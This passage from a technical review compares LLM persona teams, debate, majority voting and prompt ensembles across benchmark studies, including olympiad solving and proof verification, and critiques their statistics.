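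Before a game, the language model set numerical priorities, such as how strongly to prefer attacks on regions with fewer troops. A program then picked moves at random, with better odds for those that fitted the priorities. In one version, the model set the priorities directly while in character. In the other, it answered a personality questionnaire in character, and a fixed formula turned the answers into priorities.

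With the questionnaire and GPT-4o, personas that another model had rated as strategic thinkers tended to win more. The rank correlation between that rating and playing skill was 0.49 in one tournament and 0.40 in another. When the model set the priorities directly, the correlations were only 0.08 and 0.05. Licato and colleagues conclude that a persona alone may change the style of a model's text without substantially changing its decisions.

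The study's data suggest a slightly different conclusion, that some of the direct personas did play better than others but their descriptions did not predict which. The rankings of the direct players agreed fairly well between two tournaments, with a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the questionnaire players. If this holds in other settings, a designer can't assume that a "cautious" agent will make cautious choices, and may do better to specify the choices directly. The study doesn't show whether any persona improves play, because every player had one.

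### Persona teams against nine plain answers

None of these experiments put several personas in a team and compared the team with an equal number of plain answers. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) made this comparison in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, using 23 open models from eleven families, with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. They chose small models partly because the largest ones already answer most benchmark questions correctly, which leaves little for a team to improve. They completed more than 5,500 runs, each covering 100 questions or 40 biographies.

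A script can check the answers to four of the tasks: arithmetic expressions, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA (five-choice questions about everyday knowledge). In the fifth task, models wrote biographies of computer scientists, and judge models checked each claim against a reference article.

The debates followed Du's protocol, with three copies of a model and two rounds of revision, for nine answers in total. The control was a majority vote over nine independent answers. Persona teams debated the same way, but each agent had an unusual character in its system prompt, such as a chess grandmaster who thinks in terms of counterplay, a pathologist who reasons back from a failure to the cause of death, or a Zen master who speaks only in koans. The table gives the average accuracy over the 23 models.

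| Task | Single agent | Vote over nine | Debate | Persona debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 90.6% | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 73.9% |
| Mean of the four | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% | 81.9% |
| Correct claims in biographies | 54.6% | 64.6% | 55.6% | 51.8% |

On the four tasks that a script can check, plain debate and voting are close except on CommonsenseQA, where voting leads by 2.3 points. This agrees with most of the equal-budget tests of debate described above. Both methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

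The persona teams scored 2.9 points below the vote over the same number of answers. Debate without personas accounts for 0.4 points of that gap, and adding the personas accounts for the other 2.5. The persona teams still beat the single agent by 1.5 points, but they needed nine answers to do it.

Even that small lead may be overstated, because the single agent had to double-check its answer. Huang and colleagues found that this kind of review lowered accuracy on GSM8K, so the single agent might have scored higher without it. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, scored 17% alone on four-choice MMLU questions, which is worse than guessing, and 49% in debate.

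The loss from personas is also uneven across models. On GSM8K, the median model got one fewer question right out of 100 in a persona debate than in a plain one. Four models (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, LFM2.5 8B and Ministral 3 8B) account for 43 of the net 62 questions lost across all 23 models. On MMLU, the median change was zero. The loss was more widespread on CommonsenseQA, with a median of three questions, though Ministral again lost far more, falling from 72% to 39%. The overall loss of about 2.5 points is therefore a poor forecast for any particular model.

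The biography scores are harder to interpret. The nine-answer control pools claims from nine separate biographies, while the debate score pools claims from three, and Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that this pooling contributes to the control's margin. The personas' loss on this task also depends on the judge. Scores dropped by 7.4 points with Google's Gemma as the judge, but there was no significant drop with either of the two OpenAI judges.

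### Measuring how different the personas are

If different viewpoints make debate work, teams with the most varied personas should do best. To test this, Ferreira and colleagues measured how varied each team was. They gave each model the words "You are" followed by a persona, and recorded the model's internal activity as a long list of numbers. They then treated the lists as vectors and compared their directions, with a similarity of 1 for personas whose directions are identical and 0 for those whose directions are unrelated.

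For a team of three, the similarities form a table with three rows and three columns, and the diversity score is the determinant of that table. If the pairwise similarities are a, b and c, the score is

1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c².

The score is 1 for three unrelated personas and 0 for three identical ones. It is 0.5 if every pair has a similarity of 0.5, and 0.028 if every pair has a similarity of 0.9. The score is the square of the volume of a slanted box whose edges are the three directions, and the box gets flatter as the directions become more similar.

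Fifty personas can form 19,600 teams of three. For each model, the researchers scored every team for diversity and picked the least diverse, the most diverse, and nine at regular steps in between. Each selected team then debated the same questions. The next table shows how many percentage points the least and most diverse teams fell below a plain debate.

| Task | Least diverse personas | Most diverse personas |
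|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −4.3 | −2.7 |
| MMLU | −4.2 | −1.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | −7.3 | −4.4 |
| Correct claims in biographies | −7.1 | −3.8 |

The least diverse teams lost the most accuracy on each of these tasks, and the most diverse teams recovered between about a third and two thirds of that loss. Arithmetic scores had almost no room to change because most models already solved nearly every problem. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that personas lower accuracy and that the differences between them do not. The results support the first claim well, since even the most diverse teams scored below the plain debate on average.

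The benefit of variety is less certain, because the teams differed in more than variety. The least diverse trios consisted of near-identical characters who each judge everything by one measure. The pool has several such characters, including a financier who looks only at return on investment and an auditor who treats every input as a budget item. They may be worse at general-knowledge questions. The drop in accuracy associated with individual personas varied by up to 21 points, so a few bad choices could account for the whole difference between the least and most diverse teams. A fairer test would compare three copies of one persona with a mixed team whose members are each as accurate alone as that persona.

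Teams whose personas looked more different to the model did not give the vote a wider range of answers to combine, either. Within a given model and task, a team's place on the ladder had almost no correlation with how often its agents disagreed in the first round (−0.01 on average). This is perhaps the most important result for anyone who designs persona teams.

### Why a persona might lower accuracy

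Ferreira and colleagues propose that playing a character uses some of a small model's limited capacity, leaving less for the question. They call this a capacity tax. In its favour, stronger models tended to lose less, with a rank correlation of 0.46 between a model's ability and its result under personas. The length of the persona descriptions doesn't explain the loss, because they all had 11 to 19 words, and word count accounted for less than 9% of the variation between personas. On their account, diverse teams recover some of the loss because their members are biased in different directions, and a vote can cancel such errors. Such differences would normally produce more disagreement in the first round, but the study did not find this.

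The experiment did not measure capacity directly, and simpler explanations fit the same results. Many of the personas call for behaviour that conflicts with giving the right answer. One is an infant who cannot yet speak, much like the toddler in the Wharton study. Another always argues against the majority, and so argues for a wrong answer whenever the majority is right. A stronger model may ignore such instructions when solving a maths problem, while a weaker one may follow them too literally. The stronger model would then lose less because it is better at dropping the persona when the task requires it, regardless of its spare capacity.

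PRISM's results also fit a problem of this kind. Among models of similar size, those with more training in following system prompts lost more accuracy on MMLU when given a role. With matched experts, Llama 3.1 8B dropped by 22 points and Mistral 7B by only 1.4. A model's tendency to follow its role may therefore matter as much as its size. Separating the two explanations would require personas that are equally demanding but conflict with the task to different degrees.

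### Varying the temperature or the model

Agents can also differ in sampling temperature instead of persona. Ferreira and colleagues compared votes among samples all drawn at a temperature of 1.0 with votes among samples drawn at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.0. With 9, 15 or 21 samples, the average accuracy changed by less than half a point.

They also built 80 teams of three different models and let each team debate for three rounds. In the control, the same three models each gave three independent answers, followed by a vote over all nine. Debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%. The 95% interval for the vote's lead is 0.5 to 1.6 points, and a second set of questions gave nearly the same result. Giving more weight to the votes of more accurate models widened the lead to 1.35 points. In teams with four models and five agents, debate and voting were about equal.

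The debates did correct many errors. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for copies of one model. In ten mixed teams tracked through five rounds, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed almost flat. But the first-round figure comes from a vote over only three answers, and adding six more independent answers improved the result at least as much as two rounds of discussion.

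The members' ability mattered more than their variety. Voting scored 93.2% for teams of three strong models and 76.7% for teams of three weak ones, with mixed teams in between. In 19 cases, a debating team of weaker models beat its best member's single answer by at least ten points. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points for debate and 16.4 for the matching votes. However, each team had nine answers in this comparison, while its best member had only one.

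The paper's scores for individual models allow a rough comparison at equal budget. Eight of the models in these teams meet the paper's definition of strong. Nine votes from one of them average about 91% over the four tasks, and nine from the best, Qwen3.5 27B, reach 93.5%. So mixing strong models seems to beat resampling a typical strong model, but only roughly matches resampling the best one. A team can still be the safer choice for someone who doesn't know in advance which model is best.

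### Overflowing transcripts and other limits

An earlier version of the results made debate look worse than it was because the script counted empty answers as wrong. Every model has a context window, a limit on the text it can process at once, including its own reply. Debaters receive the other agents' answers in each round, and reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens per answer. In five of the models, the transcripts filled the window and left no room for a reply. In debates among seven copies of Qwen3.5 27B, 93% to 100% of the final answers on three tasks were empty.

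Before the correction, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points across the comparisons at matched temperatures. After the researchers reran the affected cases with a context window of about 131,000 tokens, the gap was 0.06 points. The tables above use the corrected runs. A debate among reasoning models needs a context window that can hold all the answers from all the rounds.

A second error had favoured debate, which at first led voting by 3.2 points on GPQA Diamond. The software had limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens of thinking instead of the intended 40,960. Many of the independent samples ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, while debaters could pick up a conclusion from other debaters. With the full limit, debate scored 54.3% and voting 54.9%.

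Some odd scores remain. Phi-4-mini solved 96 of the 100 arithmetic expressions as a single agent but only 67 by a vote over nine samples, which alone lowers the vote's average on that task by 1.3 points. Each score for one model is based on only 100 questions, the same ones for all 23 models. Averaging over the models removes much of the noise from sampling answers but doesn't correct for an unrepresentative set of questions.

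The persona agents also all ran at temperature 1.0, while the plain debaters ran between 0.5 and 1.0. The test with nine-sample votes suggests that this difference matters little, though a vote over nine samples can absorb more random error than a team of three. Every persona team debated, so the study does not show how nine persona agents would do if they answered separately and voted, which would be the most direct comparison with self-consistency.

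The fifty characters differ from the roles a sensible designer would choose. Almost none has any expertise in the questions, unlike the professions that Multi-expert Prompting selects for each question. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against giving small models colourful characters to make them disagree, but weaker evidence against roles that fit the task. Larger models may also handle personas better. In the largest model tested, Llama 4 Scout, the most diverse persona team beat the nine-sample vote by 87% to 83% on MMLU and by 91% to 89% on CommonsenseQA. However, each task had 100 questions, so these leads amount to only four questions and two questions.

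## Different strategies for solving and for checking Olympiad mathematics

Most of the personas that Ferreira and colleagues gave their small models were irrelevant to the questions. A mathematician wanting varied attempts at a problem would ask for different methods, such as trying small cases or working backwards. Two experiments from 2026 gave instructions of this kind to the open model gpt-oss-120b. Mixing strategies brought no visible gain over repeating one prompt in the first experiment, where agents solved olympiad problems, but it did help in the second, where they checked finished proofs.

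### Four ways to attack a problem

Nitarach ran the solving experiment as an entry to AIMO 3, the third round of a Kaggle prize competition for AI systems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 99,999, and an entry has five hours on one graphics processor to answer 50 problems. The system makes eight attempts at each problem in parallel, at temperature 1.0, and each attempt can write and run Python code. Once four attempts agree on an answer above 1, the system cancels the rest. It then takes a vote, giving more weight to attempts in which the model was more certain of its tokens.

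In the baseline, all eight attempts share one long prompt, which asks the model to understand the problem, explore several approaches, plan, execute and verify. Each alternative prompt prescribes one strategy. "Small cases first" tells the model to compute the answer for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, look for a pattern, state a conjecture and prove it. "Work backwards" tells it to list the constraints on the answer, eliminate what is impossible and construct the answer from the rest. "Classify then solve" tells it to decide whether the problem is number theory, algebra, combinatorics or geometry and apply the standard techniques of that field. Two other alternatives tell it to start by writing code or by writing equations. Nitarach tried three mixtures of prompts, and also gave all eight attempts the same alternative.

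| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Baseline prompt eight times | 39.3 (mean of 21 runs) |
| 5 baseline, 1 of each alternative | 40 |
| 3 baseline, 2 small cases, 2 backwards, 1 classify | 40 |
| 2 of each | 38 |
| Small cases eight times | 37 |
| Work backwards eight times | 39 |
| Classify eight times | 36 |
| Code first eight times | 41, 38, 34 |
| Equations first eight times | 39 |

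Nitarach concludes that performance falls steadily as diversity rises, but these scores don't establish a decline. Each mixture ran only once, while identical baseline runs ranged from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Two mixtures scored slightly above the baseline mean, and the third fell short of it by less than one standard deviation. The three average 39.3, exactly the baseline's figure. With only three runs, that average has a margin of about two problems either way, so the experiment shows no gain but can't exclude a small gain or a small loss. (The 21 baseline scores seem to include the three mixtures by mistake. The submission log lists only 18 baseline runs, and the three extra scores are 40, 40 and 38. The mean is 39.3 either way.)

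The alternatives were probably a little weaker when used alone, averaging 37.7 over seven runs. A single run can be misleading, though. The code-first prompt scored 41 on its first run, the best of any alternative, and then 38 and 34. If each mixture had scored the weighted average of its prompts, the three would have averaged about 38.2, roughly one problem below their actual average. Variety may have made up for some weaker prompts, but a difference of one problem is well within the noise.

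The strategies may also differ less than their names suggest. The baseline prompt already tells the model to look for patterns and special cases, try concrete examples, and work backwards when stuck. A specialised prompt mostly removes options, along with many of the baseline's instructions for checking the answer. This can weaken an attempt without helping it reach any solution that the baseline would have missed.

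Changing the model had a much larger effect than changing the prompt. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, also with eight attempts, averaged 31.0 over three runs. With 32 attempts it scored only 26, because each attempt had less time.

Other designers still rely on strategy prompts. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), one point above the gold-medal cutoff. In the first round, the system attempts each proof 384 times, using three versions of a model and eight prompts with strategies such as proving lemmas first or searching for counterexamples. The prompts are meant to make the attempts fail in different ways. However, the report's ablations vary the model versions and the checking but not the prompts, so the medal is not evidence that eight prompts work better than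 one.

### A correlation estimate that can only be negative

Nitarach's explanation for the missing gain is that random sampling had already made the errors independent, which left different prompts nothing to improve. The evidence is an estimate of error correlation for each problem. Suppose v of N attempts are right, and let p = v/N be the share that are right. The estimate takes the share of pairs in which both attempts are right, subtracts p², the share to expect if attempts are independent, and divides by the largest possible difference:

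r = [v(v−1) / (N(N−1)) − p²] / [p(1−p)].

All 19 estimates came out negative. In fact, no set of attempts could have given a different sign. Since v = pN, the first term in the numerator equals p(pN−1)/(N−1), and the whole numerator is

p(pN−1)/(N−1) − p² = (p²N − p − p²N + p²)/(N−1) = −p(1−p)/(N−1).

Dividing by p(1−p) leaves

r = −1/(N−1).

The estimate depends only on the number of attempts, not on how many are right. If four of eight attempts are right, it is (12/56 − 0.25)/0.25 = −0.143. If six are right, it is (30/56 − 0.5625)/0.1875, which is also −0.143. Sixteen attempts always give −0.067, and three always give −0.5. The reported values are exactly these three, plus −0.250, −0.167 and −0.100, which match five, seven and eleven attempts. Nitarach points out that −0.5 is the mathematical minimum for three attempts, but treats the values from larger samples as real measurements.

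The estimate goes wrong because it calculates the model's expected accuracy from the same few attempts whose agreement it measures. If four of eight attempts are right, setting one right attempt aside leaves three right among seven, so the chance that the next one drawn is right falls from 1/2 to 3/7. This drop is not evidence about error correlation, which means that nearly all attempts fail on some problems and almost none fail on others. Detecting that requires comparing results across problems. The method also has to leave out problems on which all attempts were right or all were wrong, and those are the best evidence of shared errors.

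The organisers' own test of gpt-oss-120b suggests a substantial positive correlation. Nitarach estimates the accuracy of a single attempt at 69%, based on the average score and the assumption that every problem is equally hard. If so, twenty attempts would all fail on fewer than one problem in ten billion. In the organisers' test, they all failed on about 4.5 of the 50. As a rough illustration, suppose the model never solves those 4.5 problems, is equally good at all the others and still averages 69%. The variance of its accuracy across problems is then 0.047, and r is 0.047/0.214, or about 0.22. By the effective-votes formula, eight attempts would count as about three. The other problems surely differ in difficulty too, so the true correlation could well be higher.

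Different strategies could therefore have improved on the baseline. They may have failed on the same problems as the baseline, or they may have helped too little to detect in single runs. The total scores don't distinguish these possibilities because they don't show which problems each strategy solved.

### Right answers that lose the vote

Regardless of the prompts' effect, the vote missed problems that the model could solve. Coverage was about 45.5 problems at twenty attempts (95% interval 43 to 48) and about 49 at a hundred. Only part of the six-problem gap between the average run's score and coverage at twenty attempts is selection loss. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, the right answer appears among eight attempts 57% of the time and among twenty attempts 88% of the time. When it appears among eight, it usually appears only once, so any wrong answer that appears twice will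 beat it.

A competitor in AIMO 3 described the same bottleneck in a talk, *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago, 2026). Given twenty attempts at each problem, an open model answered 47 problems correctly at least once. A score of 47 would have been enough for the overall prize, but no entry reached it. Nakago contrasts the competition's problems with factoring a large number, where anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. For olympiad problems, Nakago recommends having a model compare several full solutions before choosing or combining them.

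Nitarach also suggests replacing the vote with a checker but does not test one. Such a checker would have to tell a sound solution from a flawed one without knowing the answer.

### How a lenient checker goes wrong

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, studied this task on three benchmarks of written proofs that human experts had graded. The proofs came from language models, and on two of the benchmarks only a full seven marks counted as correct. The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: the share of correct proofs that the judge accepts and the share of flawed proofs that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%. The second measure is consistency, the share of proofs on which three repeated runs give the same verdict. (The paper calls this self-consistency, but it has nothing to do with the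 voting method of that name.)

With one call per proof, average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller open models scored lower mainly because they were too lenient. On average, they accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the large commercial models did, but rejected correct ones only 1.1 points more often.

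Naik and colleagues describe two ways this happens. Sometimes the judge restates the flawed argument and endorses it, as when gpt-oss-120b accepted a proof that combined several inequalities invalidly. At other times, the judge supplies a missing argument and then marks the proof as though its author had written that argument.

One of their prompts, Logic Chain Verifier, targets the first habit. For every step, the model must identify the claim and its premises, then check whether the claim follows. The prompt lists typical faults, such as reversing an if-then statement, using "without loss of generality" to skip a case that matters, or claiming a contradiction where there is none. With this prompt, the model caught the invalid inequalities.

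Another prompt, Proof Repair, makes use of the second habit. It tells the model to try to repair the proof and to ask, at each step, what would have to change if that step were wrong. If the model can name a concrete change that the proof needs, it must mark the original as incorrect, even if it would otherwise have filled the gap silently. In the paper's example, the model used this prompt to find that a case analysis had left out cases.

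### Searching for prompts on graded proofs

Naik and colleagues used the coding agent Claude Code to refine their set of prompts. They took 200 proofs, 140 of them flawed, from IMO-GradingBench, one of the three benchmarks. GPT-5 Mini described the error in each flawed proof using a correct solution and the marking scheme, and the researchers checked 15 of its descriptions. Claude Code then repeatedly rewrote the prompts. The goal was for at least one prompt to lead gpt-oss-120b to the right error in each flawed proof.

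Together, the resulting twelve prompts found the errors in 137 of the 140 proofs. Extreme Skeptic, the strictest prompt, found them in 108 by itself. The combined figure counts a proof if at least one prompt caught its errors, and it was measured on the same proofs used in the search. Twelve runs of Extreme Skeptic would also have found more than 108, but the paper doesn't report how many. Some of the prompts look fitted to particular proofs, although the instructions were to make them general. One includes a warning about lemmas that split a tree (a kind of network) by removing an edge, with the star-shaped tree as a counterexample.

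Strict prompts also reject correct proofs. On the full benchmark, individual prompts rejected up to 37.3% of them, so letting any one of twelve prompts veto a proof would discard many correct ones. Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search, this time for the set of prompts and the voting rule with the highest balanced accuracy on the same 200 proofs. After 30 iterations, they compared the leading candidates on 400 held-out proofs and kept the best.

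The winning strategy makes twelve calls using eight prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. Five calls use a general prompt that asks for a mark out of seven, and only full marks count as approval. The other seven calls each use a different specialised prompt. Among other things, these prompts tell the model to compare what the proof establishes with what the problem asked, check the conditions of every theorem the proof uses, and look for the first faulty step. The final sceptical prompt is milder than Extreme Skeptic and tells the model to ignore nitpicks. A topic prompt tells it to be lenient about computational detail in geometry and strict about missing cases in number theory.

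The ensemble raised balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points and consistency by up to 15.9 points compared with each model's best published prompt. On ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, slightly more than the stated maximum gain, and its consistency rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120b with the ensemble accepted 14% of the flawed proofs and rejected 14% of the correct ones.

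The scores on IMO-GradingBench are probably somewhat too high, because the 200 proofs used in the search make up a fifth of its 1,000 examples. Naik and colleagues don't name the source of the further 400 proofs, which they call a holdout set. Overlap can't easily explain all of the gain, though, because the search used only gpt-oss-120b as the judge, and the ensemble also helped the other open models and improved results on the other two benchmarks.

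### One prompt twelve times, and twelve prompts in one

Those gains come from comparing twelve calls with one. For a fairer test, Naik and colleagues ran the best single prompt twelve times and counted the approvals. They chose the approval threshold for this control after seeing the results, which favours the control. In another control, they merged all the prompts into one long prompt and made a single call. They ran both controls on Qwen3.5-35B and gpt-oss-120b and averaged the results over the three benchmarks.

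The ensemble of different prompts beat both controls on balanced accuracy and consistency. The merged prompt did about as well as an ordinary one, so listing more things to check in a single call was not enough. The repeated prompt had low consistency. Naik and colleagues present these results in a chart without giving the numbers, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the ensemble's lead.

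Most studies of personas lack this comparison, in which different framings did better than a repeated prompt at an equal number of calls. It doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of prompt quality. If the repeated prompt was one of the three published ones, the ensemble also had the advantage of prompts that the search had improved using graded proofs. Repeating the ensemble's general prompt twelve times, instead of five, would separate the two effects.

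A single, longer chain of reasoning is also a serious alternative to an ensemble. On a subset of 400 proofs, the ensemble without extra reasoning beat single calls at high reasoning effort, except in the balanced accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, the model for which the search had tuned the prompts. Combining the ensemble with high effort improved results further.

Naik and colleagues attribute the low consistency of the repeated prompt to correlated samples that fall close to the threshold. Suppose twelve identical calls each approve a borderline proof with probability two thirds, and eight approvals are needed to accept it. The vote accepts the proof 63% of the time, and three repetitions of the whole vote all agree only about 30% of the time. If instead eight different prompts always approve and four always reject, the average approval rate is the same but the verdict never changes. Real prompts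 lie between these two cases. A consistent verdict can still be wrong, however, since the second set of prompts would accept the proof every time even if it were flawed.

### Why variety may help a checker more than a solver

The two experiments used the same model but selected their prompts differently. Naik and colleagues searched for prompts that catch errors that others miss, and had graded proofs to test them on. Nitarach chose four plausible strategies without comparable evidence that they succeed on different problems. Searching for solving prompts in the same way might find better combinations, but neither study tried it.

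The form of the answer may also matter. A solver's wrong answers can scatter over 100,000 possible numbers, so a vote can discard them even when every call uses the same prompt. But a checker has only two possible verdicts. If it is usually too lenient, its errors will be wrong solutions it accepts, and a vote over repeated calls makes those errors more certain. A strict prompt errs in the opposite direction, so adding some strict prompts can offset the leniency.

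Experiments by Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, support this account. The team sampled up to 64 verdicts on each solution from gpt-oss-120b with one prompt and rejected a solution when enough of the verdicts were negative. The share of flawed solutions they could reject without losing too many valid ones levelled off as the number of verdicts grew. They then gave the calls different tasks, not just different attitudes to the same task. Some calls search the whole proof and smaller and smaller parts of it for errors, and others decide whether each alleged error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. With at most 5% of valid solutions wrongly rejected, the share of flawed solutions rejected rose from 38.4% to 70.4% on Putnam competition problems and from 35.9% to 58.0% on research-level problems.

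A checker's results also depend heavily on its threshold, as Moshkov and colleagues show. The system they entered at the IMO collects 16 verdicts on each proof, eight from each of two versions of the model. They tested three thresholds on 300 difficult proofs, using a jury of three other models to decide which proofs were correct.

| Approvals required | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
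|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The three rules have balanced accuracies of about 59%, 62% and 72%. Changing the threshold alone moves the score by 13 points, more than the largest gain Naik and colleagues report for their ensemble. This makes their control with one repeated prompt valuable, because it had the best available threshold and still scored lower than the ensemble.

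Balanced accuracy isn't always the right goal. Moshkov and colleagues chose unanimity, the worst of the three rules by that measure, because accepting a flawed proof does much more harm in their system than rejecting a correct one. Once a flawed proof is accepted, the search for a better one ends, whereas a rejected proof stays in the pool and can still become the final submission, so wrongly rejecting it usually just delays the result.

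No threshold helps when all the judges miss the same error. One flawed proof in this set received full marks in all 24 verdicts from three versions of the model, although a counterexample refutes its answer. At the IMO, the system's checkers and the separate jury both estimated the total at about 32 points. The official graders gave 30 because they awarded only one point each to the proofs for two problems, fewer than the models had given.

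### Voting over reworded questions

If varied framings help whenever there are only two possible verdicts, then rewording ordinary yes-or-no questions should help too. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (Rosales and Miret, 2025) tested this with older models. GPT-3.5 wrote three interpretations of each question, a model answered all three, and a majority vote decided the final answer. For example, "Is a tomato a fruit?" could become one question about botany and another about cooking. The other method gave one interpretation to three different models. The questions came from BoolQ (general knowledge), StrategyQA (questions that need several steps) and PubMedQA (medical research).

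In each of Rosales and Miret's six comparisons (three datasets, each with a GPT team and a Llama team), voting over interpretations beat the mixed team with one of the three models and lost with the other two. These scores support a narrower claim than their conclusion that varying the interpretation consistently beats varying the model. Someone who already knew which model would do best could beat the mixed team by rewording the question for that model, but the mixed team would usually do better than a model picked at random.

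Results for the vote over interpretations are just as divided compared with the plain question, with higher scores in nine of 18 cases and lower scores in the other nine.

| Model and questions | Plain question | Best single interpretation | Vote over three interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, BoolQ | 80.4% | 79.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4, StrategyQA | 74.9% | 70.6% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4, PubMedQA | 68.5% | 79.1% | 81.8% |
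| GPT-3.5, BoolQ | 54.9% | 75.2% | 72.6% |
| GPT-3.5, StrategyQA | 58.9% | 65.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-3.5, PubMedQA | 29.2% | 86.5% | 78.4% |

GPT-3.5 improved on all three datasets, but answers from its first interpretation alone scored higher than the vote on each. The interpretation prompts also included an instruction to add relevant facts before answering, so the gain may come from that instruction rather than the rewording.

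Some of the Llama results can't be right as reported. On StrategyQA, Llama 2 answered 9.1%, 6.6% and 8.1% of the questions correctly under the three interpretations. Even if these sets of questions didn't overlap, only 23.8% of questions would have received a correct answer under any interpretation, yet the reported score for the vote is 53.8%. The scoring rules may explain the discrepancy, since individual replies without a recognisable yes or no counted as wrong, and the vote may have handled them differently. The discrepancy matters for the conclusion because the Llama teams had the paper's largest gains from voting.

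Unlike Naik and colleagues, Rosales and Miret did not use labelled examples to choose the wordings or the voting threshold. They also did not include a control in which a model answered the same wording three times. If it kept the instruction to add relevant facts, this control would show whether the different wordings contributed anything.

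## Persona panels for grading and interpretation

Proofs and yes-or-no questions have right answers, so a new framing is useful only if it helps agents find them. But when people compare stories or grade advice, they can disagree without anyone being wrong. On such tasks, a panel with different viewpoints might provide information that even a very good single answer lacks.

### Judging which stories are alike

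*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition built on judgments of this kind. Each item has an anchor story and two candidates, and a system must pick the candidate more similar to the anchor. In an example from the guidelines, Anna loses her purse, and Dan finds it and returns it. In story A, Brian loses a backpack and finds it himself. In story B, which is the reference answer, Alex loses an engagement ring, and Karen finds it and returns it. The organisers told annotators to consider theme, course of action and outcome, but did not tell them how to weigh these. The real items use short plot summaries from Wikipedia, and the organisers kept only items on which two language models disagreed.

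*Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the competition that used 31 personas. Eighteen were "practitioners" with a professional or theoretical approach, such as a psychoanalyst, a postcolonial critic and a data scientist. The other 13 were "lay people", including a taxi driver, a nurse, a pirate and a mediocre eighth-grader. Each persona ran on three open models and rated how similar each candidate was to the anchor. Votes were combined by simple majority, either within one model or across all 93 persona-model pairs. The table gives results on the 200 development items, averaged over ten runs.

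| | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 27B | gpt-oss-20b | Three models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average practitioner | 69.2% | 71.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% |
| Average lay person | 69.6% | 73.1% | 56.8% | 71.7% |
| Vote of 18 practitioners | 74.2% | 74.1% | 60.2% | 76.0% |
| Vote of 13 lay people | 73.5% | 74.5% | 59.1% | 75.3% |
| Vote of all 31 | 74.3% | 74.5% | 60.8% | 75.8% |
| Error correlation, practitioners | 0.366 | 0.516 | 0.211 | 0.388 |
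| Error correlation, lay people | 0.406 | 0.620 | 0.236 | 0.461 |

In the combined column, even an "average" persona combines answers from all three models. Individually, the practitioners were slightly less accurate than the lay people, but their errors were less correlated. By the effective-votes formula, the 18 practitioners count as about 2.4 independent votes and the 13 lay people as about 2.0. Voting added 5.0 points for the practitioners and 3.6 for the lay people, so the practitioners ended up more accurate.

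The practitioners' final lead of 0.7 points is only one or two items out of 200, and the lay people stayed ahead on Gemma, the most accurate model. Random panels of 13 practitioners, which match the lay set in size, averaged 75.8%. The difference in correlation is more convincing. Erratic answers can also lower correlation, but a persona run repeatedly gave its usual answer about equally often in both sets (82.1% for practitioners and 82.4% for lay people). The practitioners therefore probably differed from one another because of their instructions rather than random noise.

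### Whether the vote needed personas

Upravitelev and colleagues compare the cross-model vote's 75.8% with 67.7% for the best individual persona, a tour guide. This comparison overstates the gain because the tour guide's score is an average over three models, and gpt-oss-20b lowers it. On Gemma alone, the tour guide scored 73.6% and the eighth-grader 74.5%, the same as Gemma's vote over all 31 personas. The cross-model vote beat that eighth-grader by 1.3 points, using 93 answers instead of one. But nobody could have known in advance that the eighth-grader would do best, so the average persona is a fairer baseline. Voting beat it by two to three points on Gemma and about five on Qwen.

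The paper reports no control with repeated samples from one prompt, so it is unclear how much of this gain required personas. The experiment ran every persona ten times on every item, so a vote over one persona's ten runs would have required no new model calls. The other natural control would have been a prompt without a persona.

The nearest substitute comes from another entry, which used a different model on the same 200 items. *CascadeMind at SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Kawada and Holyoak, 2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which story was closer, using one prompt and no personas. A single vote scored 68.0%, eight votes 76.5%, and a majority over three calls 78.0%. Eight plain samples gained 8.5 points over one, more than 31 personas gained on any of the three open models. Each Gemini vote was only a choice of A or B, while each persona wrote out themes, evidence and an explanation. Accuracy levels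 aren't comparable across models, but repeated sampling can produce a gain of this size without personas.

On the 400 test items, the simple persona vote scored 70.25%. Kawada and Holyoak's full system, which requests more votes when the first eight are split, scored 72.75%, a difference of ten items that could easily be chance. The winning entry scored 78.0%. It also took a vote over repeated answers from one model, but it analysed theme, action and outcome separately on difficult items.

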